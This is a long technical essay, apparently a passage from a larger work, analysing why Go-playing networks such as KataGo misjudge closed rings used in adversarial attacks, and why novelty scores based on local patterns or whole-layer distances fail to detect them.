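This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three pairs and one control, and the comparison between checkpoints uses only one board. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the retrained checkpoints differ from the attacked one on an ordinary board, so some of the change may be unrelated to rings. The study is also purely correlational. To show that the channels cause the error, one would have to set them to their open-ring values while the network evaluates the closed ring, and check whether the evaluation becomes correct. Because the checkpoints already diverge around layer 21, they also caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root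 cause. These channels may only pass on an error from an earlier layer.

The pairs rule out one simple explanation for why a novelty measure might fail, which is that the network's features are the same whether the ring is open or closed. If they were, the value head would give both boards the same estimate, but its estimates differ.

But a large difference between the two boards does not mean that either one lies far from the training data. Suppose the channels at layer 26 track something like how safe a large group is. Closing a ring would then push them towards the values they normally take when a large group really is safe, so the activations would be wrong for that board but still typical of training. The faint difference in the third pair fits this idea, and Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the ring in that pair is alive whatever illusion the closed shape creates.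 One could test the idea by checking how often the two strongest channels take such values on ordinary training boards.

### How a distance can hide two channels

Even if the two channels took values that are rare in training, a distance computed over the whole layer could miss them. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Summarise each of the 256 channels by its mean over the board, and scale these means so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 across the training boards. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed. The squared distance from the centre of the training data,

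$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{256} x_i^2 ,$$

is then the Mahalanobis score. On training boards it has mean 256 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\times 256}\approx 22.6$.

If closing a ring moves two channels by four standard deviations each, the expected score rises by $2\times 4^2 = 32$, to 288. That is a very large change for each channel, but it is only 1.4 times the total score's standard deviation. A threshold that marks 5% of training boards as novel would be about 294, so the measure would miss about 60% of the ring boards.

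A score computed from those two channels alone has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 on training boards. The same increase of 32 is now 16 standard deviations, and the score would mark practically every ring board as novel. In general, moving $k$ out of $d$ channels by $m$ standard deviations raises the total by

$$\frac{k\,m^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

standard deviations. Every channel that has nothing to do with rings increases $d$ and makes the ring harder to detect.

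Looking only at the useful channels would help, but picking them requires knowing about rings. A score based on the largest single deviation among the 256 channels doesn't require that knowledge, and at the same false alarm rate it would catch about 85% of the ring boards in this example. That figure relies on the normal distribution, under which very large values almost never occur by chance. If ordinary boards often produce extreme values in some channel, the threshold has to go up and the advantage shrinks.

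Real channels are also correlated, and nobody has measured how far a ring shifts them relative to their spread over training boards. A shift of ten standard deviations in each channel would add 200 to the total, enough to exceed any reasonable threshold. The example shows only that a network's features can contain a clear sign of the ring while a distance computed over all the features barely changes.

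### Adding stones that should not matter

The edits to the ring boards remove an error that KataGo was already making. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues instead took positions that a program judged correctly and added one or two pointless stones to make it go wrong.

To decide which stones are pointless, they used a stronger program as an *examiner*, namely KataGo with 800 visits. Write $V$ for the examiner's estimate, $v$ for the target program's estimate, $s$ for the original position and $s'$ for the edited one. In one version of the attack, an edit succeeds if

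$$\lvert V(s)-V(s')\rvert \le 0.1,\quad \lvert v(s)-V(s)\rvert \le 0.15,\quad \lvert v(s')-V(s')\rvert \ge 0.5 .$$

The added stones barely change the examiner's estimate, but the target, which was right before the edit, is badly wrong afterwards. Another version searches for edits that make the target choose a losing move. The added stones had to lie inside territory that one player already controlled, where another stone normally achieves nothing.

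Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 games between strong human or machine players. Without search, KataGo's value estimate failed in almost every game, and its choice of move failed in 92%. Search helped, but on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, KataGo with 50 visits still gave a badly wrong estimate in 58% and chose a losing move in 68%.

These percentages count games in which the attack found at least one bad position. An average game had about 600,000 candidate positions, and the attack needed about 128,000 evaluations on average to find one where KataGo's network would choose a losing move. The attack can therefore find a failure in almost every game even if failures are rare among the candidates.

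Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and could quickly confirm in 90% of cases that the added stones were pointless. They recognised all of the target's bad moves as bad when it had played without search, and 70% when it had searched.

Wang and colleagues object that the edited positions are unrealistic, because KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones are the latest of those moves. They add that an opponent who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

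Lan and colleagues' own results support this objection. In one of their examples, Black can kill a large white group with a move at the bottom edge. After they add two stones elsewhere, KataGo with 50 visits saves four black stones instead. But if the input gives White's earlier move near the fight as the latest one, the network finds the right move even without search. They also averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves. This lowered the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. The order of moves therefore accounts for part of the weakness, though many attacks still worked.

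So at least some of these positions may be unusual in ways the board does not show. A measure based only on the stones would detect almost nothing unusual, but one that included the last few moves might detect something. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot steer a game into the positions they find, so these positions do not count as exploited states. An opponent can, by contrast, create a closed ring in play.

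Their method would probably have missed the ring pairs as well. It accepts two boards as equivalent only if its examiner, KataGo, gives them similar estimates. In positions from the cyclic attack, KataGo often chooses a losing move even with more than 800 visits. If it still misjudged the ring after 800 visits, opening the ring would change its estimate, and the method would discard the pair as two different situations. Judging equivalence by eye, as the Go expert did for the ring pairs, avoids this problem but is far slower.

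### Consistency tests in chess

The rules of chess make some pairs of positions equivalent, so no examiner or expert has to confirm that they are. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such pairs to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that combines a network with search, much as KataGo does. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the range.

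| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

Rotation works only on boards without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction. Large contradictions are rare, but in one position from a master-level game, the program recommended a move that cut its own estimate of its winning chances from 68% to zero.

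The boards without pawns are artificial and seldom occur in master games, while the other three tests used positions from a database of real games. If unusual boards were the main source of error, the first row should have a much higher rate than the others. At the lower threshold, its rate is almost the same as the second row's. At the higher threshold, it is three times as large, but Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections of each pawnless board, which gives each one more chances to fail. The table offers little support for the idea that errors occur mainly on unusual boards.

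A deliberate search finds the large errors more often. Fluri and colleagues used a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. At 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones. Using eight times as many visits cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

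Similar tests on language models give much worse results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate 500 pawnless chess positions, each in its original form and rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. But the original positions were created by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, so both boards in each pair were strange. The failures therefore show that the answers depend on how a position is written down, but they provide little evidence about whether unfamiliar positions cause more errors than familiar ones.

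Inconsistency can also come from the search. Méndez and colleagues reported in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (2023) that Stockfish, another superhuman program, often evaluates equivalent positions differently. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), reproduced this at the original search depth of only ten half-moves. Stockfish was far more consistent with deeper search and positions from real games, and for each position they found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. They traced most of the differences to the order in which the search examines the legal moves. Reflecting a board can change that order, and a shallow search may then stop with a different answer.

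KataGo's network evaluates the two boards in each ring pair differently even without search, so the order of moves in a search cannot explain the difference. The error must already be present in the network's own estimates, and the tests with a billion visits showed that more search does not reliably remove it.

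## Why a network might misjudge a ring

Wu thinks these errors occur because KataGo's network counts a group's liberties by a method that works on almost every group but fails when the group closes into a large loop.

### Passing counts from stone to stone

Most layers of KataGo's network are *convolutions* with three-by-three *kernels*. Each of these layers combines a point only with its eight neighbours, so information about a stone ten points away takes ten layers to arrive. The few layers that average over the whole board send the same values to every point, and those values don't show which stones are connected.

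Wu suggests that the network uses some channels to keep running totals of liberties. If a total of three reaches a stone from its eastern neighbour, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, a total of four continues west. Other channels carry totals the opposite way, and a total stops where it meets an enemy stone. Training adjusts each layer separately, in small steps that each lower the loss a little, and Wu thinks it could easily arrive at a scheme like this.

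The method is exact on a *tree*, a group that branches but never rejoins itself. Only one route connects any two stones of a tree, so each liberty reaches a given stone once. A ring has two routes between any two stones, and a total can travel all the way round and start again. Unless the total carries some record of where it has been, the network counts the same liberties again on each lap.

Small loops are common in Go. Four stones in a square form one, and so do the eight stones around an eye. Wu expects no trouble from these, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training data contains many examples. The network also needs to recognise small loops to tell whether a group has two eyes.

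### Two concepts of liberty

Wu distinguishes two concepts that a network might learn. The correct one is the size of a set. If $G$ is the group and $E(i)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $i$, the number of liberties is

$$\Bigl|\bigcup_{i\in G}E(i)\Bigr| .$$

An empty point counts once, however many of the group's stones touch it.

The other concept is a sum. Let $l(i)$ be the number of liberties credited to stone $i$, and let $T(i,j)$ be the total that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$. Then

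$$T(i,j)=l(i)+\sum_{k\neq j}T(k,i),$$

where $k$ runs over the stones of the group next to $i$. The condition $k\neq j$ stops a total from turning straight back. Wu also includes a penalty for empty points that the group touches from several sides, and here the numbers $l(i)$ already allow for it. On a tree the sum ends at the tips of the branches and gives the correct count. On a ring it never ends.

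The sum would also work on rings if the network recorded every stone and empty point it had already visited, but that takes extra memory and a more complicated computation. Wu compares leaving out this record to a common programming mistake, writing a program that follows links without checking for places it has already visited. The program is shorter without the check, but it fails when the links form a loop.

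Training on ordinary games does little to favor the set. The two rules differ much only on large loops, and the difference affects the result only if the group is in real danger. Wu estimates that this combination is so rare that getting it wrong every time would barely raise the average error. A small difference in how easily training finds each rule could therefore determine which one the network learns.

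Wu had no direct evidence that KataGo uses the sum. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, meaning that the weakness comes mainly from the way convolutional networks pass information and the shortage of rings in the data. He acknowledged that some details could be wrong.

### Twenty stones with five liberties

An invented example illustrates the double counting. Number twenty connected stones from 1 to 20, and give one liberty each to stones 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. Let $R(t,i)$ be the total that has reached stone $i$ from the lower-numbered side after $t$ steps, starting from zero. The rule is

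$$R(t+1,i)=R(t,i-1)+l(i-1).$$

Its mirror image, $L(t+1,i)=L(t,i+1)+l(i+1)$, carries totals the other way. Each stone's estimate is $R+L+l(i)$. On an open chain, stone 1 receives no total from below and stone 20 receives none from above, but on a ring these two stones are neighbours, so they pass totals to each other. The table follows stone 3, which has no liberty of its own.

| Steps | Chain: $R$ | Chain: $L$ | Chain: estimate | Ring: $R$ | Ring: $L$ | Ring: estimate |
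|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Every stone's estimate on the chain settles at the correct value of 5 within 19 steps. On the ring, the count from each direction grows by 5 every 20 steps. After 40 steps each count is 10, and the estimate is 20, four times the true number.

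Suppose the ring has five liberties and is in a race with an enemy group that has eight. The ring is losing, but an estimate of 10 or 20 liberties makes it look safe. Cutting the loop at any one link, without changing the liberties, turns the ring into a chain and brings the estimate back to five.

Stopping early would not solve the problem. After ten steps the estimate for the ring is only one too high, but the estimate for the chain is still one too low, and a longer chain would need even more steps. A real network does not have to repeat the same rule at every layer, and its totals might level off. The example therefore shows the direction of the error but not its size in KataGo.

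### How well the account fits KataGo

The edited boards are the best evidence for Wu's account, because opening a ring without changing its liberties removed the error, as the example predicts.

KataGo's predictions for many ring positions also changed greatly within two months of such positions being added to its training. This supports the idea that examples had been too scarce, but it is little evidence for or against the liberty-counting explanation, since examples would help correct almost any mistake. Wu noticed that some kinds of ring position seemed harder to learn than others, which looks more like learning case by case than learning the correct general concept.

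Miscounting liberties cannot fully explain the error, because KataGo receives some of the counts as input. In Wu's 2019 design, the input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. The network therefore has the correct count shortly before a capture, yet KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The account can accommodate this if the network also passes along counts of eyes. The network could then count a ring's only eye twice, and its estimate would stay high as the ring's outside liberties disappeared.

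Most of the large groups that the adversary captured with its early strategy were not rings, so double counting around a loop cannot explain KataGo's mistakes about them. KataGo may be unreliable about large groups in general, with its mistakes about rings persisting through the most search. But the early strategy almost never worked at 4,096 visits, so the two weaknesses could also be separate.

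The team behind the attack also tried networks with larger kernels, which move information several points per layer, but these handled rings no better. However, the team trained them on KataGo's old self-play games, which had too few rings and whose results KataGo's own mistakes had helped produce. Larger kernels also keep no record of visited stones, so a running total could still go round a ring more than once. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that information simply travels too slowly, but it is little evidence against Wu's account.

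### A network that can look across the whole board

A *vision transformer* is a more informative test. It divides the board into small patches, and each layer can pass information directly between any two of them, however far apart. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and search but replaced its convolutional layers with a vision transformer that used patches of two by two points. They trained networks of 4, 8 and then 16 layers, starting each larger one on games played by the smaller ones. All the games came from transformers, so the final network did not learn its mistakes from KataGo's games. This took the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 graphics processor, under 4% of what KataGo had needed.

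The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network but still became very strong. Its estimated Elo rating was 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games the team arranged against professionals at the higher setting. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional. It lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after making mistakes in a complicated corner pattern known to trouble other Go programs, then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that pattern.

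The adversary trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits with no further training, close to its rate against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the transformer, for the equivalent of 409 days on a V100. It then won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, using a ring.

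As a control, the team trained a ten-block convolutional network under similar conditions. It was about as strong as the eight-layer transformer and also lost heavily to the retrained adversary, so the retrained adversary was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger, but the convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

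The transformer's sixteen layers might be too few to trace a ring around a large board. Tseng and colleagues argue that a shallow network should then do better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But the retrained adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a hand-built ring on an 11-by-11 board even with 512 visits. They acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

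The experiment shows that a network can misjudge rings without convolutions, but it does not rule out the rest of Wu's account. Although a transformer can compare any two patches directly, it still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, which depends on the links between neighbouring stones. It could learn a sum that keeps no record of visited stones, as a convolutional network might, because such a sum is nearly always right.

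### Architecture, self-play or too few rings

Tseng and colleagues instead consider self-play a likely explanation, since convolutions have been ruled out as the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly on rings. The mistake may also go unpunished because both copies share it.

The two explanations can both be true. In the online discussion where Wu gave his explanation, another participant imagined a network that cannot recognise rings. Training against an adversary might teach it to avoid rings in the top left corner. The adversary would then switch to the top right, and by the time the network had learned to avoid rings there, it might have forgotten to avoid them in the top left. In this scenario, the architecture prevents a general solution, and training keeps replacing one partial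 solution with another.

Networks that never learned from self-play provide a useful comparison. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong human players. One network used only convolutions, and the other replaced three of its blocks with transformer blocks.

Both networks then played the cyclic adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of these games and the hybrid lost 23.9%. Ju and colleagues also had each network predict who would own the points of the board at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error on the ring positions was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of 1, so the convolutional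 network's predictions were confidently wrong, and the hybrid's were on average no better than predicting 0.

| | Learned from self-play | Learned from human games |
|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional** | KataGo, 4,096 visits: lost 97% | Lost 70% of games starting with a ring |
| **With transformer layers** | Transformer, 65,536 visits: lost 78% to a retrained adversary | Lost 24% of games starting with a ring |

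The percentages are comparable only within the right-hand column, because the games in the left-hand column started from an empty board, against differently trained adversaries. In the right-hand column, the convolutional network fails even though it was trained without self-play, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness either. This evidence is limited because Ju and colleagues report no matching games from positions without rings, so some of the losses may come from poor play in general.

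Architecture seems to matter somewhat. The hybrid lost about a third as often as the convolutional network and was better at judging *ladders*, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board. But Ju and colleagues do not report training an adversary against the hybrid. The transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues also looked fairly safe until its adversary was trained for longer.

All four networks had little chance to learn about dangerous rings, whether from professional-level human games or from self-play. The scarcity of these rings is therefore the explanation that fits every result in the table, although self-play may contribute by making them even rarer or by leaving mistakes unpunished. A cleaner test would train the same network several times by self-play, varying only how many games start with a ring.

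### Looking for the rule inside a network

Direct evidence would have to come from *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Little of this research has been done on Go networks. Du (2023) studied Leela Zero with the *logit lens*, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction as if that layer were the last. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, Du only measured how far these predictions diverged.

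*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also cites findings that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. If Go networks judge groups in the same way, they may have no single mechanism that counts liberties. Rings could be positions where many rough rules happen to be wrong in the same direction.

The closest parallel to Wu's running totals comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network uses its activations to extend a plan along a path. The activations faded as they spread, and when the researchers changed the network's weights to make them spread farther, the network solved a level it had previously failed. This is causal evidence that a game-playing network can rely on signals that spread step by step, though it does not show that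 KataGo counts liberties that way.

A similar intervention could test Wu's account. Researchers would look for channels that behave like running totals, then block the signal between two neighbouring stones of a ring while leaving the board unchanged. If the evaluation became correct whichever pair they chose, the double-counting account would be much stronger.

### When a ring looks like an ordinary group

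Wu's account gives one reason why a misjudged position might not look unusual to the network. In the example, the ring has an estimate of 10 after 20 steps, the same as an ordinary open group with ten liberties. If later layers receive only that number, they treat the ring as they have correctly learned to treat the ordinary group. A novelty measure that used only this number would give both groups the same score.

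Under this account, the rarity of rings makes the error possible, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular network will make it. The set and the sum agree on nearly all training positions, so the data does little to determine which one a network learns. A network that had learned the set would count a ring's liberties correctly, even if rings were just as rare in its training data.

The overcount could also make the ring detectable. After 40 steps the estimate in the example is 20, and a longer computation would raise it further. If the totals exceeded any that open groups produce, a measure that monitored the right channel would detect the ring. So whether the ring looks familiar or strange depends on where the totals level off.

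Disagreement between networks might not reveal these errors. If the sum is easier to learn, networks trained from different starting weights could all learn it and make similar errors on the same rings. The four separately trained programs that Wu tried all misjudge rings, so an ensemble of them could agree closely on a ring's value and still be wrong.

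## A ring and a spiral with identical local pattern counts

The two boards of a one-stone pair still differ in up to twelve local patterns, so a sensitive enough count could distinguish them. The following example, constructed with only black stones, removes that difference. Nobody would play this way, but both boards are legal because White could pass every turn.

Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left. Board A has a closed square ring along rows 3 and 13 and columns 3 and 13, and a separate bar on row 17 from column 3 to column 15. Board B has a single open spiral that starts at row 3, column 3, and runs right to column 15, down to row 15, left to column 3, up to row 7, and right to column 11.

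```
      Board A                Board B
...................    ...................
...................    ...................
..###########......    ..#############....
..#.........#......    ..............#....
..#.........#......    ..............#....
..#.........#......    ..............#....
..#.........#......    ..#########...#....
..#.........#......    ..#...........#....
..#.........#......    ..#...........#....
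..#.........#......    ..#...........#....
..#.........#......    ..#...........#....
..#.........#......    ..#...........#....
..###########......    ..#...........#....
...................    ..#...........#....
...................    ..#############....
...................    ...................
..#############....    ...................
...................    ...................
...................    ...................
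```

### Checking the counts

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Stones | 40 + 13 = 53 | 13 + 12 + 12 + 8 + 8 = 53 |
| Horizontal steps between neighbouring stones | 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 | 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 |
| Vertical steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Corners | one of each of the four kinds | one of each of the four kinds |
| Loose ends | one left, one right | one left, one right |
| Liberties | 76 + 28 = 104 | 104 |
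| Groups | 2 | 1 |
| Closed rings | 1 | 0 |

The 53 stones have 104 liberties on either board. Each stone has four neighbouring points, which makes 212 in total. Each of the 52 steps joins two stones and so removes two points from the total, leaving 108 after all the steps. At each of the four corners, one empty point on the inside touches two stones, so the total counts it twice. Subtracting these four duplicates gives 104.

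The three-by-three patterns take slightly more work. Parallel strands always have at least three empty lines between them, so no three-by-three window can see two strands at once. Corners and ends are at least eight steps apart, so no window sees two of those either. That leaves five kinds of window, and each board has the same number of each:

| What the window contains | Windows on each board |
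|---|---|
| A corner stone | 4 × 9 = 36 |
| An end stone | 2 × 9 = 18 |
| Only a horizontal stretch | 69 |
| Only a vertical stretch | 42 |
| No stones | 124 |

The total is 289, the number of three-by-three windows that fit on the board. The individual patterns within each row of the table also match, because both boards have the same kinds of corners and ends, and a window looks the same anywhere along a straight stretch. Windows that hang over the edge contain no stones on either board.

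A score computed from these counts alone cannot separate the ring from the spiral, because both have the same counts. This is true whether the score is a likelihood, a Mahalanobis distance or the output of a large neural network, and more training data would not change it.

*Google matrix analysis of directed networks* (2014) reports that Georgeot and Giraud used this kind of description to model Go from Japanese tournament records, treating three-by-three patterns as the basic kinds of move.

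The example does not cover scores that use larger windows or the positions of stones. A five-by-five window with its top and bottom rows full and the rest empty occurs seven times on Board A and five times on Board B, so counting these windows would separate the boards. Counting stones on the third line from the edge would also separate them, because Board A has 34 and Board B has 22, but that difference is unrelated to the ring.

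Larger windows have the same problem on larger boards. Stretching both drawings by the same factor keeps all the totals equal and moves the strands farther apart. For any odd window width $w$, this gives a matching pair on a board $9w-8$ points wide. Three-by-three windows therefore can't distinguish the ring from the spiral on a 19-by-19 board, and five-by-five windows can't on a 37-by-37 board.

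### What Minsky and Papert proved

Mathematicians have known about this difficulty since the 1960s. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied machines that decide whether a picture has some property by adding up the results of many small tests. Each test $\varphi_i$ looks at part of the picture $X$ and returns 0 or 1. The machine answers yes if

$$f(X)=\sum_i a_i\,\varphi_i(X) > \theta ,$$

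where the weights $a_i$ and the threshold $\theta$ are fixed numbers. One of their theorems concerns machines in which every test is confined to a region of limited diameter. No such machine can decide, for all figures, whether the figure is connected.

The proof needs only four figures. One can picture each as three long parallel bars with a short link at each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If the two links join different pairs, all three bars are connected in an S shape. If both links join the same pair, those two bars form a closed ring and the third bar is separate. Apart from some bending, the S is the shape on Board B, and the ring with the separate bar is the shape on Board A.

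Let $X_{00}$ be the figure with both links at the top, $X_{10}$ and $X_{01}$ the figures with one link moved to the bottom, and $X_{11}$ the figure with both moved. If the bars are long enough, no test can see both ends, so the effects of the two moves simply add:

$$f(X_{11}) = f(X_{10}) + f(X_{01}) - f(X_{00}).$$

A correct machine must give the connected figures $X_{10}$ and $X_{01}$ totals above $\theta$, and the disconnected figure $X_{00}$ a total of at most $\theta$. But then $f(X_{11})$ is also above $\theta$, so the machine wrongly accepts $X_{11}$, which is disconnected.

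This theorem covers weights that depend on a test's location, which the ring-and-spiral example does not, because pattern counts ignore position. But the theorem applies only to weighted sums, whereas the example shows that no formula using only pattern counts can tell the two shapes apart, since their counts are identical.

The machine still fails on large enough grids when each test can look at a fixed number of scattered points. The *order* of a property is the smallest $k$ for which some machine can compute it with tests of at most $k$ points each, wherever those points lie. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, showed that connectedness has no finite order, meaning that the required $k$ grows without limit as the grid grows, at least in proportion to the square root of the number of points. On a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join up, the machine would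 need tests that look at many hundreds of points.

They also gave a small pair of figures with equal counts. In each, four full rows of four squares alternate with three connecting rows, and the figure is connected only if every connecting row has at least one filled square. The figure is connected when the connecting rows have 1, 1 and 4 filled squares, but not when they have 3, 3 and 0. In both cases, the connecting rows contain six filled squares, which form six pairs in the same row and nine pairs in different rows. A machine that weighs only single squares and pairs, and treats all the connecting rows alike, so cannot distinguish the two figures.

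These results do not show that KataGo's network is unable to recognise a ring. Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as a proof against neural networks in general, when it had demonstrated serious limits only for one-layer perceptrons. KataGo's network has many layers, and each can build on what earlier ones computed. Even for one-layer machines, the theorem on order concerns grids of increasing size. DeLiang Wang points out in *On Connectedness* (2000) that a machine for a grid of fixed size could have a separate detector for every connected figure, although the number of detectors would be impractically large.

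The theorems bear more directly on novelty scores that add up local evidence, because those have the same form as $f(X)$.

### Why Board A needs the bar

The bar on Board A looks like padding, but without it the counts could not match. The *Euler number* of a figure is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes. For stones on a board, it equals

$$E = (\text{stones}) - (\text{neighbouring pairs}) + (\text{full two-by-two squares}),$$

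so one can calculate it from local counts alone. Both boards have $E = 53 - 52 + 0 = 1$. Board A has two pieces and one hole, and Board B has one piece and no hole.

Any two boards with the same local counts therefore have the same difference between the number of pieces and the number of holes. A ring adds a hole, so Board A needs an extra piece to keep that difference the same.

A topological property of a figure is one that survives stretching and bending. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert prove that if a machine of limited order computes such a property on grids of every size, using tests of at most $k$ points, its answer depends only on $E$ (leaving aside the empty figure). The machine can compute the number of pieces minus the number of holes, but not either number separately.

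Van der Werf's old program Ponnuki is a practical example. It plays a simplified form of Go in which the first capture wins. Its evaluation adds up liberties over the whole board, including empty points two and three steps from a stone, and caps the difference between the players at 3. It then subtracts four times the difference in Euler numbers. Van der Werf chose the Euler number because favoring a low value rewards both connecting stones and making eyes, and because a program can calculate it quickly with a two-by-two window.

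With no white stones on the board, Black's lead in liberties far exceeds the cap, so the evaluation is $3 - 4\times 1 = -1$ for both Board A and Board B. Joining two groups and closing a ring each lower the Euler number by one, so we can't tell them apart from that number alone.

### Following the stones

A procedure that follows the stones from neighbour to neighbour can tell the boards apart. It marks any black stone, then its black neighbours, then theirs, until there are no new ones to mark. On Board B this reaches all 53 stones. On Board A it stops after 13 or 40, depending on where it started. The number of starts needed to cover every stone is the number of groups, and subtracting $E$ gives the number of holes, which is $2-1=1$ for Board A and $1-1=0$ for Board B.

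Checking whether a figure is connected takes very little memory. Minsky and Papert describe a procedure that scans the grid, walks around each boundary it meets, and stores only two locations at a time. On a Go board, nine bits are enough to store a location. Connectedness is hard for their one-layer machines because all the tests run independently, so the result of one test can't determine which part of the grid another test examines.

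One can find enclosed areas directly by starting from the edge of the board and spreading between adjacent points that have no black stone. This reaches all 308 points without a black stone on Board B, but misses the 81 points inside the ring on Board A.

On a real board, if the procedure spreads only along the lines, the diagonal black stones of a crosscut block it, and it wrongly reports an open ring as closed. Letting it also spread diagonally, and through both white stones and empty points, fixes this.

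Some networks can also do the tracing. DeLiang Wang used a grid of *oscillators*, units that repeatedly switch on and off. Neighbouring units that belong to the figure synchronise, while a shared inhibitor keeps separate pieces out of sync. The number of times the inhibitor switches on per cycle equals the number of pieces. On a 30-by-30 grid, the network recognised a drawing of a cup as one piece and the written word "cup" as three. If the units for empty points also oscillate, a ring produces a separate signal for its hole.

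### Persistent homology

A hole count is the same for the eight stones around a one-point eye as for a ring around half the board. *Persistent homology* adds a measure of size by building a shape up in stages and recording when each piece or hole appears and disappears.

On a Go board, one could start with the black stones and add the other points in order of their distance from the nearest black stone, counted in steps along the lines. The ring on Board A has a hole from the start, which disappears at distance 5, when the centre fills in. The hole in a one-point eye disappears at distance 1. Board B has no hole at the start, but one appears at distance 2, when the gaps in the spiral fill, and disappears at distance 4. A hole that is present from the start and remains until a large distance therefore indicates a large closed ring.

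Other ways of building the shape can give different answers. *Explainable Prediction of High-Speed Solar Wind Streams driven by Coronal Holes* (2026) illustrates the method on handwritten digits, where a "0" has one main hole and an "8" has two. It notes that the method's behaviour depends on how one prepares the image and the order in which one adds the points. *Shape-Aware Topological Representation for Pipeline Hyperbola Detection in GPR Data* (2025) treats each pixel as a solid square. Squares that share a corner are then connected, so this version would count diagonal stones as joined and a ring with a crosscut as closed. A version for Go should instead treat stones as points and join only neighbours along a line.

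Research on novelty already uses persistent homology, but mostly on neural networks and their internal features. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses a network's internal features to represent each input as a point in a high-dimensional space, then adds up how long the loops in the resulting cloud of points last. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to network activations to detect unfamiliar images. Loops were short-lived even for those images, and average and maximum lifetimes may not be the best statistics for detection, according to the paper. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies persistent homology to neural networks themselves.

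A loop in a cloud of features is unrelated to a loop of stones, because boards with rings could form one compact cluster in feature space and boards without them could lie around a circle. Detecting a ring on a single board requires applying the method to the board itself, as the solar wind study does with its images.

### Choosing the feature in advance

A novelty score responds strongly to rings once the description includes them. Suppose one training position in a thousand contains a large closed ring, and the description records this as 1 or 0. The value 1 is then about 31.6 standard deviations from the mean and adds about 999 to a Mahalanobis score. It would add more if rings were rarer. With 19,683 pattern counts also in the description, 999 is about five times the score's standard deviation, again assuming the other features are independent and normally distributed.

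But choosing this feature requires knowing about rings, just as picking out the two channels at layer 26 did. Before the cyclic attack, there was no obvious reason to prefer rings to the number of groups, the length of the longest wall or any other large-scale property. A ring detector would also miss any exploit that doesn't involve a ring.

The detector would also raise false alarms. In one of the one-stone pairs, the closed ring is alive, but the detector would flag that board just as it flags a board where the ring is dead, because both have the same unusual shape.

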